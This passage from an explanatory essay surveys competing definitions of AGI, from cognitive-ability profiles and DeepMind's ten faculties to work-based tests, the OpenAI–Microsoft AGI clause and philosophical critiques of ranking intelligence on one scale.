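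A profile like this can help with forecasting because it shows what is missing. The AI Frontiers article *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* estimates how large an advance is needed in each of seven areas where the two models lost many points. From smallest to largest, its categories are ordinary engineering, a breakthrough like the one behind the first reasoning models of 2024, and a change on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

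### Adding up a jagged profile

Because the ten abilities have equal weights, GPT-5's 57% is also its average score. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to favor breadth and that other choices would be reasonable. Other ways of combining the same ten numbers give very different results:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten abilities | 27% | 57% |
| Average without long-term memory storage | 30% | 63% |
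| Score of the weakest ability | 0% | 0% |

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A system could score 90% with no ability to form new memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. Scoring by the weakest ability instead hides strengths in other areas. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get 0%, even though GPT-5 is far more capable, and any improvement that left memory storage unchanged would not raise the score.

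Fourati proposes a compromise based on the generalized mean:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. For two abilities with scores of 90% and 10%, the result is 50% when p is 1, 30% as p approaches 0, and 18% when p is −1. Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

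He applied this to an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%. GPT-5 scored 16% at p = 0 and 0% at p = −1, and its final score was 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. He then imagined a successor identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% on memory storage. With the published scores, that change raises the ordinary average only from 57% to 60%, but it raises the result at p = 0 from about 15% to 54%. Fixing a severe weakness therefore raises this measure far more than improving a strength does.

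The exact numbers mean very little, however. If any ability scores zero, the true result is 0% whenever p is zero or less. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a floor of one in a million. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5's result at p = 0 would be about 39% rather than 15%, and there is no psychological basis for choosing one floor over another. He also points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model, are closer to his 24% than to the average. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated scales to agree. Later models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within a year.

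After brain surgery in 1953, an American named Henry Molaison could form almost no new long-term memories. He still scored above average on an IQ test, and he could reason and hold a conversation, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. Scoring him by his weakest ability would give him a zero, which would be absurd. Averaging his abilities would better reflect his intelligence but poorly predict whether he could hold an ordinary job. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile of abilities along with the total, which is sensible because the total can't both summarize a person's intelligence and show gaps like Molaison's.

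GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage is open to dispute. People who use these models for long projects often give them enormous amounts of text to reread each time, or let them search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. But if only results matter, a system that reliably finds what it needs in its own notes remembers it, just as a person with a good diary does. The memory features that models used on ARC-AGI-3 also raise the question of whether notes count as memory. The practical objection is better than the objection that notes aren't real memory, because researchers can test whether the notes still work after several weeks.

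### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own list of mental abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The list draws on psychology and neuroscience more broadly than CHC does. Shane Legg co-authored both this paper and *Levels of AGI*, although his formula with Hutter was designed to avoid using humans as the standard.

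Eight of the ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking, such as how likely it is to be wrong. Executive functions include planning and resisting a habitual response. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several building blocks.

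Both lists have ten entries, but they only partly overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues list mathematics as one entry and reading and writing as another, and test social understanding as part of reasoning and knowledge. Burnell and colleagues list attention, metacognition and social cognition separately. They leave out speed because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking, but they want testers to measure it separately. If every entry counted equally, the same system could get quite different totals on the two lists.

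In DeepMind's procedure, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty.

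Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile rather than combining the ten results into a total. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median on all ten should do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anybody in the sample at anything, although Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions from such a result. They considered requiring a system to equal the best person in the sample but rejected this because the best score varies too much by chance.

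Nobody has yet published such a profile of a real system. The three in the paper are hypothetical, because good tests exist for only some of the faculties. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Until those tests exist, the framework can't show how close any model is to AGI.

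### Whether human tests work on machines

Psychologists validated their tests on people, and the same test can measure something different in a machine. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

Speed is a clear example. People who react quickly to a sound or picture tend to do better on other mental tests, so reaction time is useful evidence of how well they think. In a language model, reaction time depends largely on how the developer's servers handle sound and images. GPT-5 got 3 of the 10 points for speed, one each for reading, writing and arithmetic, and none for the seven tests that involve tasks such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer. Better engineering could raise that score without making the model better at thinking.

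Spelling tests have a similar problem. One item in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests asks for the missing letter in "do_r". A child who gets it wrong probably hasn't learned the word. GPT-4 had trouble with such questions because language models receive text in chunks, often whole words, rather than separate letters, so its mistakes don't suggest a poor vocabulary.

A deeper difficulty is that CHC groups abilities by how scores correlate across people, and those correlations may not hold across machines. A person who can solve calculus problems can almost certainly count the people in a picture, so testers don't need to check. With a machine, they have to test each ability separately.

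All of these teams anticipated the objection. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers must check whether human tests are suitable for computers before using them, and they preferred tasks that people value in real life. Morris, Altman and colleagues add that a list of human abilities may lead researchers to overlook skills that only machines have. Hendrycks and colleagues define each ability by a kind of task rather than a particular set of questions, so passing one set is not enough. They advise testers to reword questions or use similar ones to catch models that trained on the answers.

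Burnell and colleagues want each faculty tested with several tasks in different formats, along with independent checks and a statement of how uncertain each score is. A model might do well on multiple-choice reasoning problems but badly when it has to write out the answer, so using a single format could mislead testers. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on real work.

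These precautions would catch many bad tests, but they can't show that "attention" or "working memory" is a useful way to divide up what a machine does. To show that, researchers would need evidence that the scores predict practical performance. For example, systems that score low on planning should tend to fail at long projects, and a system that improves its score should then fail less often. Until someone has shown this for most of the ten abilities, a low score is a good reason to look for a practical weakness, but a high score is only weak evidence that there is none.

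### Which humans

A definition based on human abilities also needs to specify which humans. A system that drafts wills could easily beat the median adult, who has never drafted one, and still lose to the median lawyer. People who agree about the quality of its wills could therefore call it superhuman, human-level or inadequate, depending on whom they compare it with.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised), an essay that argues against building AGI, gives separate names to three of these standards, which most public arguments just call "AGI". "Weak" AGI performs tasks at the average human level. "Partial" AGI performs most tasks at the level of human experts but with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI can do roughly all human intellectual tasks by itself, at or beyond expert level.

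The choice can affect a score without anyone noticing. To show how a profile works, Morris, Altman and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the human average on two tests. They expressed the gap in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 13.20. The human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so the model was (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5, or 1.99, standard deviations above average. On the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or 1.02 standard deviations below.

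The two results measure the model against very different groups of people, though they look comparable. Students have to do well in an earlier contest to enter AIME, and the paper treats them as experts, but it compares the puzzle score with an ordinary human average. Against ordinary adults, the model's lead in mathematics would be much larger, and so would its measured jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. They say that data is easier to find for average adults, but that experts matter more for questions about safety or jobs. For computer break-ins, for instance, the useful comparison is with expert programmers.

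DeepMind's team chose adults with a high-school education because it wanted a wide range of people with fully developed abilities and some formal schooling. Hendrycks and colleagues don't use "well-educated" to mean having a college degree. A score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every ability they test.

Very few people, if any, meet that description. Even the median is a demanding standard when it applies to every ability at once. If the ten faculties in DeepMind's framework were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them, because the chance is one half to the tenth power. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but it must be well below half. A system that just passed this test would be more evenly capable than most people in the sample, but many of them would still beat it at whatever they do best.

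A sample of ordinary adults is also a poor guide to the top of the human range. A thousand people chosen at random might include no research mathematicians, so a system could beat all of them at mathematics and still be far below the best humans. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

The right group of people to compare a machine with depends on the question being asked, not on the nature of intelligence. The median adult is a reasonable reference for judging whether a machine has the general competence that people take for granted in one another. Skilled workers are the right comparison for predicting what employers will do with it, and the best experts for predicting whether it will make discoveries that people couldn't. Comparing a system with both ordinary adults and specialists on each ability would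 answer all three questions, but would require paying many specialists to take tests.

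## AGI defined by the work it can do

Most people care about a system's mental abilities only because of what it can do with them. AI companies and forecasters therefore often ignore those abilities and define AGI by the work a system can do. Under these definitions, a system that does an accountant's job as well as an accountant counts equally whether it remembers its clients or rereads their files every morning. The definitions differ mainly in how much work the system must be able to do and whether anybody has to be using it.

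### OpenAI's Charter and its five levels

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that drafts better contracts than lawyers do, but needs a lawyer to direct each step, isn't highly autonomous and doesn't qualify. A system that only matches people at most work doesn't qualify either. The Charter doesn't limit the work to thinking, so read literally, the definition covers jobs like plumbing and nursing, and software would probably need capable robots to meet it.

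Paraphrases of the Charter often change the test. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's AGI as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human", which leaves out physical work and counts matching a human as enough. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* applies "most" to people instead of work, so the system has to outperform most humans. OpenAI itself has also used a definition that doesn't mention work. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

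Even the exact wording leaves open how to count "most". Suppose an economy has 40 office workers who earn $100,000 a year and 60 manual workers who earn $40,000. An AI that outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual workers can do only 40% of the jobs, but those jobs pay most of the wages ($4 million of $6.4 million, or about 63%).

In July 2024, OpenAI gave its staff a five-level scale for tracking progress. The Decoder lists the levels as chatbots that hold conversations, reasoners that solve problems at a human level, agents that can take actions, innovators that can make inventions, and systems that do the work of an entire organization. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, adds that a reasoner must do basic problem solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. OpenAI's executives placed the company at the first level,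 close to the second.

Goldman points out that AGI is not on the scale. A system that could run a company by itself would probably meet the Charter's definition, but only if most kinds of companies could use it. The levels also describe kinds of work without stating how well or how widely a system must do them. A model might help invent a drug but book a flight badly, and the scale doesn't specify whether that model is an innovator.

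### High-level machine intelligence

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but the term has two different definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, gives both. A survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined HLMI as machine intelligence that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In the later surveys led by Katja Grace, HLMI is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

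A machine that did 60% of jobs about as well as a typical person would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second. The first resembles the Charter's definition, but a machine can qualify by matching people rather than outperforming them. The second is stricter than the Charter's in that it covers every task, and it also includes a condition about cost.

Grace's surveys include a separate question about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents estimate when such machines could be built, and are told to think about feasibility, not adoption. This contradicts Sarma and colleagues, who write that the milestone requires deployment as well as capability. Respondents expected full automation decades later than HLMI, even though occupations are made of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able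 to do every occupation.

### Transformative and powerful AI

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't list tasks or compare AI with humans. A few narrow systems could satisfy it if they changed the world enough. Even a machine that could do any job would have to be used before it qualified.

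According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. An acceleration from 3% a year to 30% would cut the time the world economy takes to double from about 23 years to under three. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed a lower threshold. Reuters reports that he dismissed declarations of AGI as benchmark hacking and named 10% world growth as the real measure of success. At that annual rate, the economy would double in a little over seven years.

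Karnofsky later described a capability that might produce such effects, which he called PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". AI would have this capability if it could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term "AGI" because he finds it imprecise and too closely tied to science fiction. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he instead described "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could use a computer in every way a remote worker can and work on a task for days or weeks without supervision. It would not need a body, but could operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Millions of copies would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or together. He summed this up as "a country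 of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's description covers quantity and speed as well as skill. A single Nobel-level system that worked at human speed and could not be copied would not meet it, though it would match or beat people under many of the other definitions. Including quantity and speed makes sense if the question is how fast AI could change the world, since a million more brilliant scientists might change far more than one would.

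### Milestones on the way to automated research

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks several milestones in place of one threshold:

| Milestone | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | It can replace the whole programming staff of a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | It can replace all the company's human researchers too |
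| Superintelligent AI researcher | Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | It is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Most of the early milestones concern AI research because of Good's argument about machines that design better machines. An automated coder would be narrow by the Charter's standards, but the forecasters treat it as an early sign that the later milestones are approaching.

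TED-AI is close to what many people mean by AGI, but its standard is the best experts instead of typical workers. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. They note that its tasks include learning new skills and adapting to new situations, which covers some of what Chollet wanted to measure. The definition excludes physical work, so a TED-AI could do almost any job that can be done remotely and still be unable to fix a sink.

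The milestones with "twice the lead" are harder to apply because they depend on measuring how far one researcher is ahead of another. Forecasters can estimate this from how much each would speed up a project, but only roughly.

### Adding time, teams and autonomy

Most of these definitions don't distinguish a task that takes a minute from one that takes a year. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, added a time limit in *Clarifying and Predicting AGI* (2023). He called a system a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time *t* to do the task. A one-second AGI would recognize objects in pictures and answer trivia. A one-hour AGI would sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI would supervise large projects or write a new operating system.

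The time limit applies to the people, so a machine that finishes a month of human work in ten minutes still counts as beating them at a one-month task. Long tasks are harder for machines partly because mistakes accumulate. If a system has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step and never corrects its errors, it finishes a 10-step job about 90% of the time and a 100-step job only 37% of the time.

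Ngo then added the number of experts the AI is compared with. A (*t*,*n*)-AGI beats *n* experts who work together for time *t*. A (one hour, one)-AGI would do well on exams, while a (one year, one thousand)-AGI would outperform a large research institute. Ngo suggested thinking of superintelligence as roughly a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

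Ngo's definition replaces a vague "human level" with two numbers that can rise separately, and it lets people say precisely how far apart they think AGI and superintelligence are. But a higher *n* doesn't make the test harder on every task, since a thousand novelists would probably not write a better novel than one good novelist. The definition also keeps the phrase "most cognitive tasks", so it shares the Charter's problem of how to count tasks.

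Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and wrote *Keep the Future Human*, considers the parts of the Charter's definition separately. He reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and is most worried about systems that combine high levels of all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, while a chatbot can answer questions on nearly any subject but does nothing until someone asks. Aguirre wants developers to build systems that lack at least one of the three, such as powerful tools that stay under human direction.

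Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* also requires "full" AGI, the expert-level kind, to learn efficiently. It acknowledges that no human could meet this definition. Only a large group of top experts could, so in Ngo's terms the standard already involves a high *n*. Because it lists autonomy separately, the scheme can describe an expert-level system that people have deliberately kept dependent on them, whereas under the Charter's definition such a system is simply not AGI.

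### The clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

OpenAI's definition of AGI once had legal force. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI licensed only "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about these terms, because people in the industry considered AGI a fantasy.

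The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition, which is almost the same as the Charter's: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter uses the plural "systems", so a collection of specialized programs that together did most work might satisfy it but not the contract, a difference that could have mattered in court.

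A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a profit requirement to the definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave investors. According to that account, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as a condition added to the Charter's test.

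The figure therefore meant profit. Aguirre gives it as revenue, which would be a much lower bar, because a company can take in $100 billion and still lose money. The amount came from the limits on investors' returns in a company OpenAI created in 2019, which totaled $100 billion for the early investors, and not from how much an AGI might earn. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, thought the limit was so high that it was hardly constraining, according to emails that GeekWire obtained from court filings. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft aimed for a $92 billion return in its planning documents from early 2023.

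Although the profit test looked more exact than the Charter, somebody still had to judge what OpenAI's systems could earn, because the test required only the "ability to generate" the money. OpenAI also had a financial interest in that judgment. Reuters puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at about 20% of revenue, and most of those payments would have ended with AGI. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

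In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI on its own. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration, and that the revenue payments would continue until it did. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel's decision or 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so it would lose much less from a declaration than before.

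The panel lasted six months. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The Decoder and Willison conclude that the AGI clause is gone, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that OpenAI no longer has a duty to announce AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI published new principles the same month, which put less weight on AGI than the Charter did.

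Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters. Vague early contracts led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight after a 2008 hurricane, so issuers moved to precise triggers such as the wind speed at a named place. But a precise trigger can miss what the contract is meant to cover. Wind speed can be low where the damage is high, and a popular app that no one would call AGI could make $100 billion in profit. The companies didn't find a trigger that was both easy to check and close to what they meant. The problem may return, since The Information has reported that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on a stock market listing or on AGI.

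### Deployment, changing jobs and the law

The main advantage of defining AGI by work is that people already observe work. Employers judge whether jobs are done well, and governments record hours and wages. A forecaster can predict when AI will be able to drive a truck or audit a company, and others can later check the prediction. Someone who defines AGI by abilities such as working memory first has to show that a test of working memory measures the same thing in a machine as in a person.

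A definition of AGI that depends on observed effects could miss an AGI for years, because people take time to make use of what a technology can do. Sarma and colleagues separate three dates: when a system with a given ability first exists, when people widely use it, and when its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. After American factories began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the whole sector. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with one large motor, and the big gains came after they redesigned their factories around many small ones.

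Defenders of the ability-based definitions reply that these definitions don't depend on whether anyone uses the systems. Grace's surveys explicitly exclude adoption, and the Charter requires systems to outperform people but doesn't require anyone to use them. The reply works, but it gives up part of the advantage of defining AGI by work, because nobody can observe a machine doing work it hasn't been given. Testers have to set up trials instead, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can show whether a system has broad, real-world abilities.

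Karnofsky wanted to know about AI's effects, so under his definition a long delay before they appear is one of the things to forecast. The drawback is that nobody can confirm transformative AI until the transformation has begun, which is too late for a warning. PASTA helps because it gives forecasters an ability to look for beforehand. The delay may be shorter than it was for electricity, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and capable AI could help companies reorganize around it. Amodei still expects delays. He predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years rather than a few weeks, because cells grow at their own speed and clinical trials take time.

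Jobs also change, so what counts as "most work" depends on the date. In 1800 most American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2% do. Tractors and combine harvesters can outperform people at a large part of the work of 1800, but nobody thinks they are AGI. A worse problem for the Charter is that when a machine does a task for almost nothing, the task stops earning anybody much money, as happened to the people called "computers" who did arithmetic by hand. If "economically valuable" means whatever people are still paid well to do, the remaining work will always tend to be what AI can't do, and machines might never qualify as AGI however capable they became.

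A natural solution is to fix the list of work at a particular date, much as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure inflation. The AI Futures Project does something similar when it compares its automated coder with human programmers working without AI. But a fixed list goes out of date, and a system could meet the definition by mastering jobs that no longer matter. Aguirre's definition and TED-AI handle this better because both require the ability to learn new skills, and a machine that can learn any new job as well as people do will keep up as jobs change.

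Law and cost can also prevent a machine from doing work it is capable of. A system might diagnose patients better than doctors do but be legally barred from signing prescriptions. Grace handles such cases by telling survey respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Proponents of other ability-based definitions can treat permission as a separate question, as Morris and colleagues did with autonomy. Under an effects-based definition, a system does not count as AGI if the law prevents it from having the required effects.

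Cost is harder to set aside, since employers care about it and the definitions treat it differently. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than people but cost far more per game. Astra therefore outperformed people in the Charter's sense but failed Grace's condition of "more cheaply". If the definition includes cost, a price cut could turn a system into HLMI without making it more capable. Employment forecasters may accept that, because a price cut can change who gets hired.

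This definition is much less useful to people who worry about misuse. A hospital's rules can stop a system from treating patients, but they don't stop a criminal from using a stolen copy to break into the hospital's computers, and a criminal may be willing to pay far more than an employer would. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend basing security measures on what systems can do, and basing labor and education policy on their measured effects on the economy.

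## The case against ranking intelligence on one ladder

Most of the definitions so far produce some kind of total. OpenAI counts kinds of paid work, Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores on ten mental abilities, and Legg and Hutter add up performance in every environment a computer could simulate. These totals can be used to rank systems from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. Some philosophers and computer scientists object that intelligence has too many separate parts for a single ranking, or that systems can be ranked only after someone decides which tasks matter.

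Much of the dispute depends on whether abilities rise and fall together, which researchers can measure. A single scale loses little if they do, but it hides most of what people want to know if abilities vary independently.

### Strange intelligence

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, give the fullest version of the critics' case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They argue against the "linear model", which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Talk of an "intelligence explosion" relies on this model because it treats intelligence as a quantity that can rise sharply.

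The linear model uses humans as its main marker, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel call that marker shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled. It shifts because people drop a skill from the standard once machines acquire it, as they did with chess. The complaint about shifting is the weakest of the three, because people should change a test when they discover it is bad.

Vagueness is a bigger problem. Suppose somebody scores a system on every kind of mental task and combines the results into one weighted average. Somebody else could choose equally sensible weights and get a very different number. GPT-5's ten ability scores average 57%, for example, but the lowest is 0%, so its overall score depends on how much each ability counts. The Legg–Hutter score has the same problem because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

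The human standard has been called unprincipled because it favors one species. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, though they can't spell. People learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract propositions, and they can't sense electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. A human standard is still reasonable for finding out whether machines can do what people do, but it then reflects what people care about, and we can learn little from it about intelligence in general.

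Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that there is any single thing to measure. Picking out objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take very complex processing, but it isn't clear that they depend on one ability. Language models already beat the average person on IQ tests, but this doesn't settle whether they are AGI, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines.

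Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, except that they deny anyone can add up the results across goals and environments without arbitrary choices. They call minds that work like typical human minds "familiar" and minds that don't "strange". Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is the strangest intelligence people have met.

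### Savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which have a jagged profile. She counted the chatbots of a few years ago among them. She defines "strict AGI" as a machine whose performance on ordinary cognitive tasks nobody could tell from a normal human's. Chatbots would have to get worse at some things to qualify, since no normal person has read millions of books.

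AI could therefore go from narrow systems to savants to superintelligence without ever becoming AGI in the strict sense, much as Gubrud guessed in 1997. Schneider warns that people who wait for a human-like machine as the sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard.

This argument alone doesn't refute the linear model. A machine could pass through a human level overall without having a human mix of strengths, just as a hiker must pass the three-quarter mark to reach the summit but can take any path to it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the comparison but deny that the summit or the three-quarter mark is well defined. They want to drop the three levels.

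They also predict that people will keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two have different designs. The argument about weights doesn't support this prediction. A different design is a reason to expect different weaknesses, but a machine could still outperform people even at the tasks it does worst. Chess programs work very differently from a grandmaster's brain, and grandmasters can no longer beat them.

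Their advice about errors is more useful. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person notices and still make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Experiments in 2019 by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This weakens the claim by critics that such errors prove the programs understand nothing. People also fall for optical illusions, and we don't treat that as evidence that they lack general intelligence.

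On this view, neither one bizarre mistake nor one brilliant IQ score can settle whether a system has general intelligence. That conflicts with Morris and colleagues' rule that a system isn't AGI if it fails at tasks people can typically do.

### Which tasks, and how often

In *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), Angshul Majumdar proves formal versions of the complaint about weights. He defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing, time and data. To qualify, an agent must have a high chance of doing well on a task drawn at random and meet other conditions, such as learning quickly and coping with small changes to a task.

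Majumdar's central proof shows that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. An agent that translates well and drives badly can pass if translation is the only task, but it fails if driving is the only task. Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the distribution.

The proof assumes that the agent scores above the passing mark on some tasks and below it on others. Another of Majumdar's theorems shows that an agent's average score under the least favorable distribution of tasks equals its score on its worst task. An agent that reaches the required average even on its worst task therefore passes under every distribution, and nobody has to choose one. No person could do that for a wide set of tasks, so the theorems count against calling humans "general" as much as they count against calling machines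 "general".

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy a system's status as AGI, but the supporting theorem covers only shifts larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%, about 4% of the total weight would have to move onto the tasks it fails to disqualify it. A further result is that no program can decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. Testers can still estimate how well a particular system does on a sample of tasks.

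Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, made a similar point about people in December 2025. He said that human intelligence is highly specialized, so calling human-level ability "general" makes no sense. In his view, people seem general to themselves because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but he argued that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that humans evolved to hunt and gather but also invented chess and jet airliners.

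LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that what a brain could do with unlimited paper matters less than what it does efficiently. He noted that the optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each one is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting them into "yes" and "no". The brain's connections can store only enough information to represent a vanishingly small fraction of these ways.

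The calculation is correct, but nearly all of those ways of sorting are random, and nobody would want to use them. By this count, every physical system is extremely specialized, so the count can't show that people are more specialized than machines. Hassabis is right that people can learn an unusually wide range of things that matter to them, but LeCun is also right that using the word "general" involves an unstated choice of which things to count, as Majumdar's proof also shows.

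### A contested goal

Some critics think the choice of tasks is political. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that, like health, both describes something and approves of it. They argue that every definition of AGI therefore contains a judgment about what is worth doing. OpenAI's Charter favors paid work, which leaves out raising one's own children. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, but Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.

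Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a definition can reflect values, but they object that AI companies present these value choices as technical ones, and they want many more people to help make them. This is a good argument about who should choose the tasks, but it doesn't make the results subjective. Whether a machine can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, for example, doesn't depend on who chose that test.

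In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied several families of definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on psychological testing and on learning efficiency did not, and the economic ones could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so the exercise only illustrates how they can disagree. Aguilera Briones predicts that better AI won't necessarily end the disagreement, because the definitions measure different things. That seems right while systems meet some definitions and miss others, but there would be little left to dispute about a system that met them all.

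The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject AGI for another reason, arguing in their 2025 essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone* that no threshold of ability will have sudden effects on the world. The first nuclear explosion was unmistakable and had immediate consequences, whereas a new AI system affects the economy only as people find uses for it and reorganize their work, which can take decades. The slow spread of electric motors through factories supports their argument. It is weaker for AI research, because the companies that build the models can start using them at once.

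### The g factor in people

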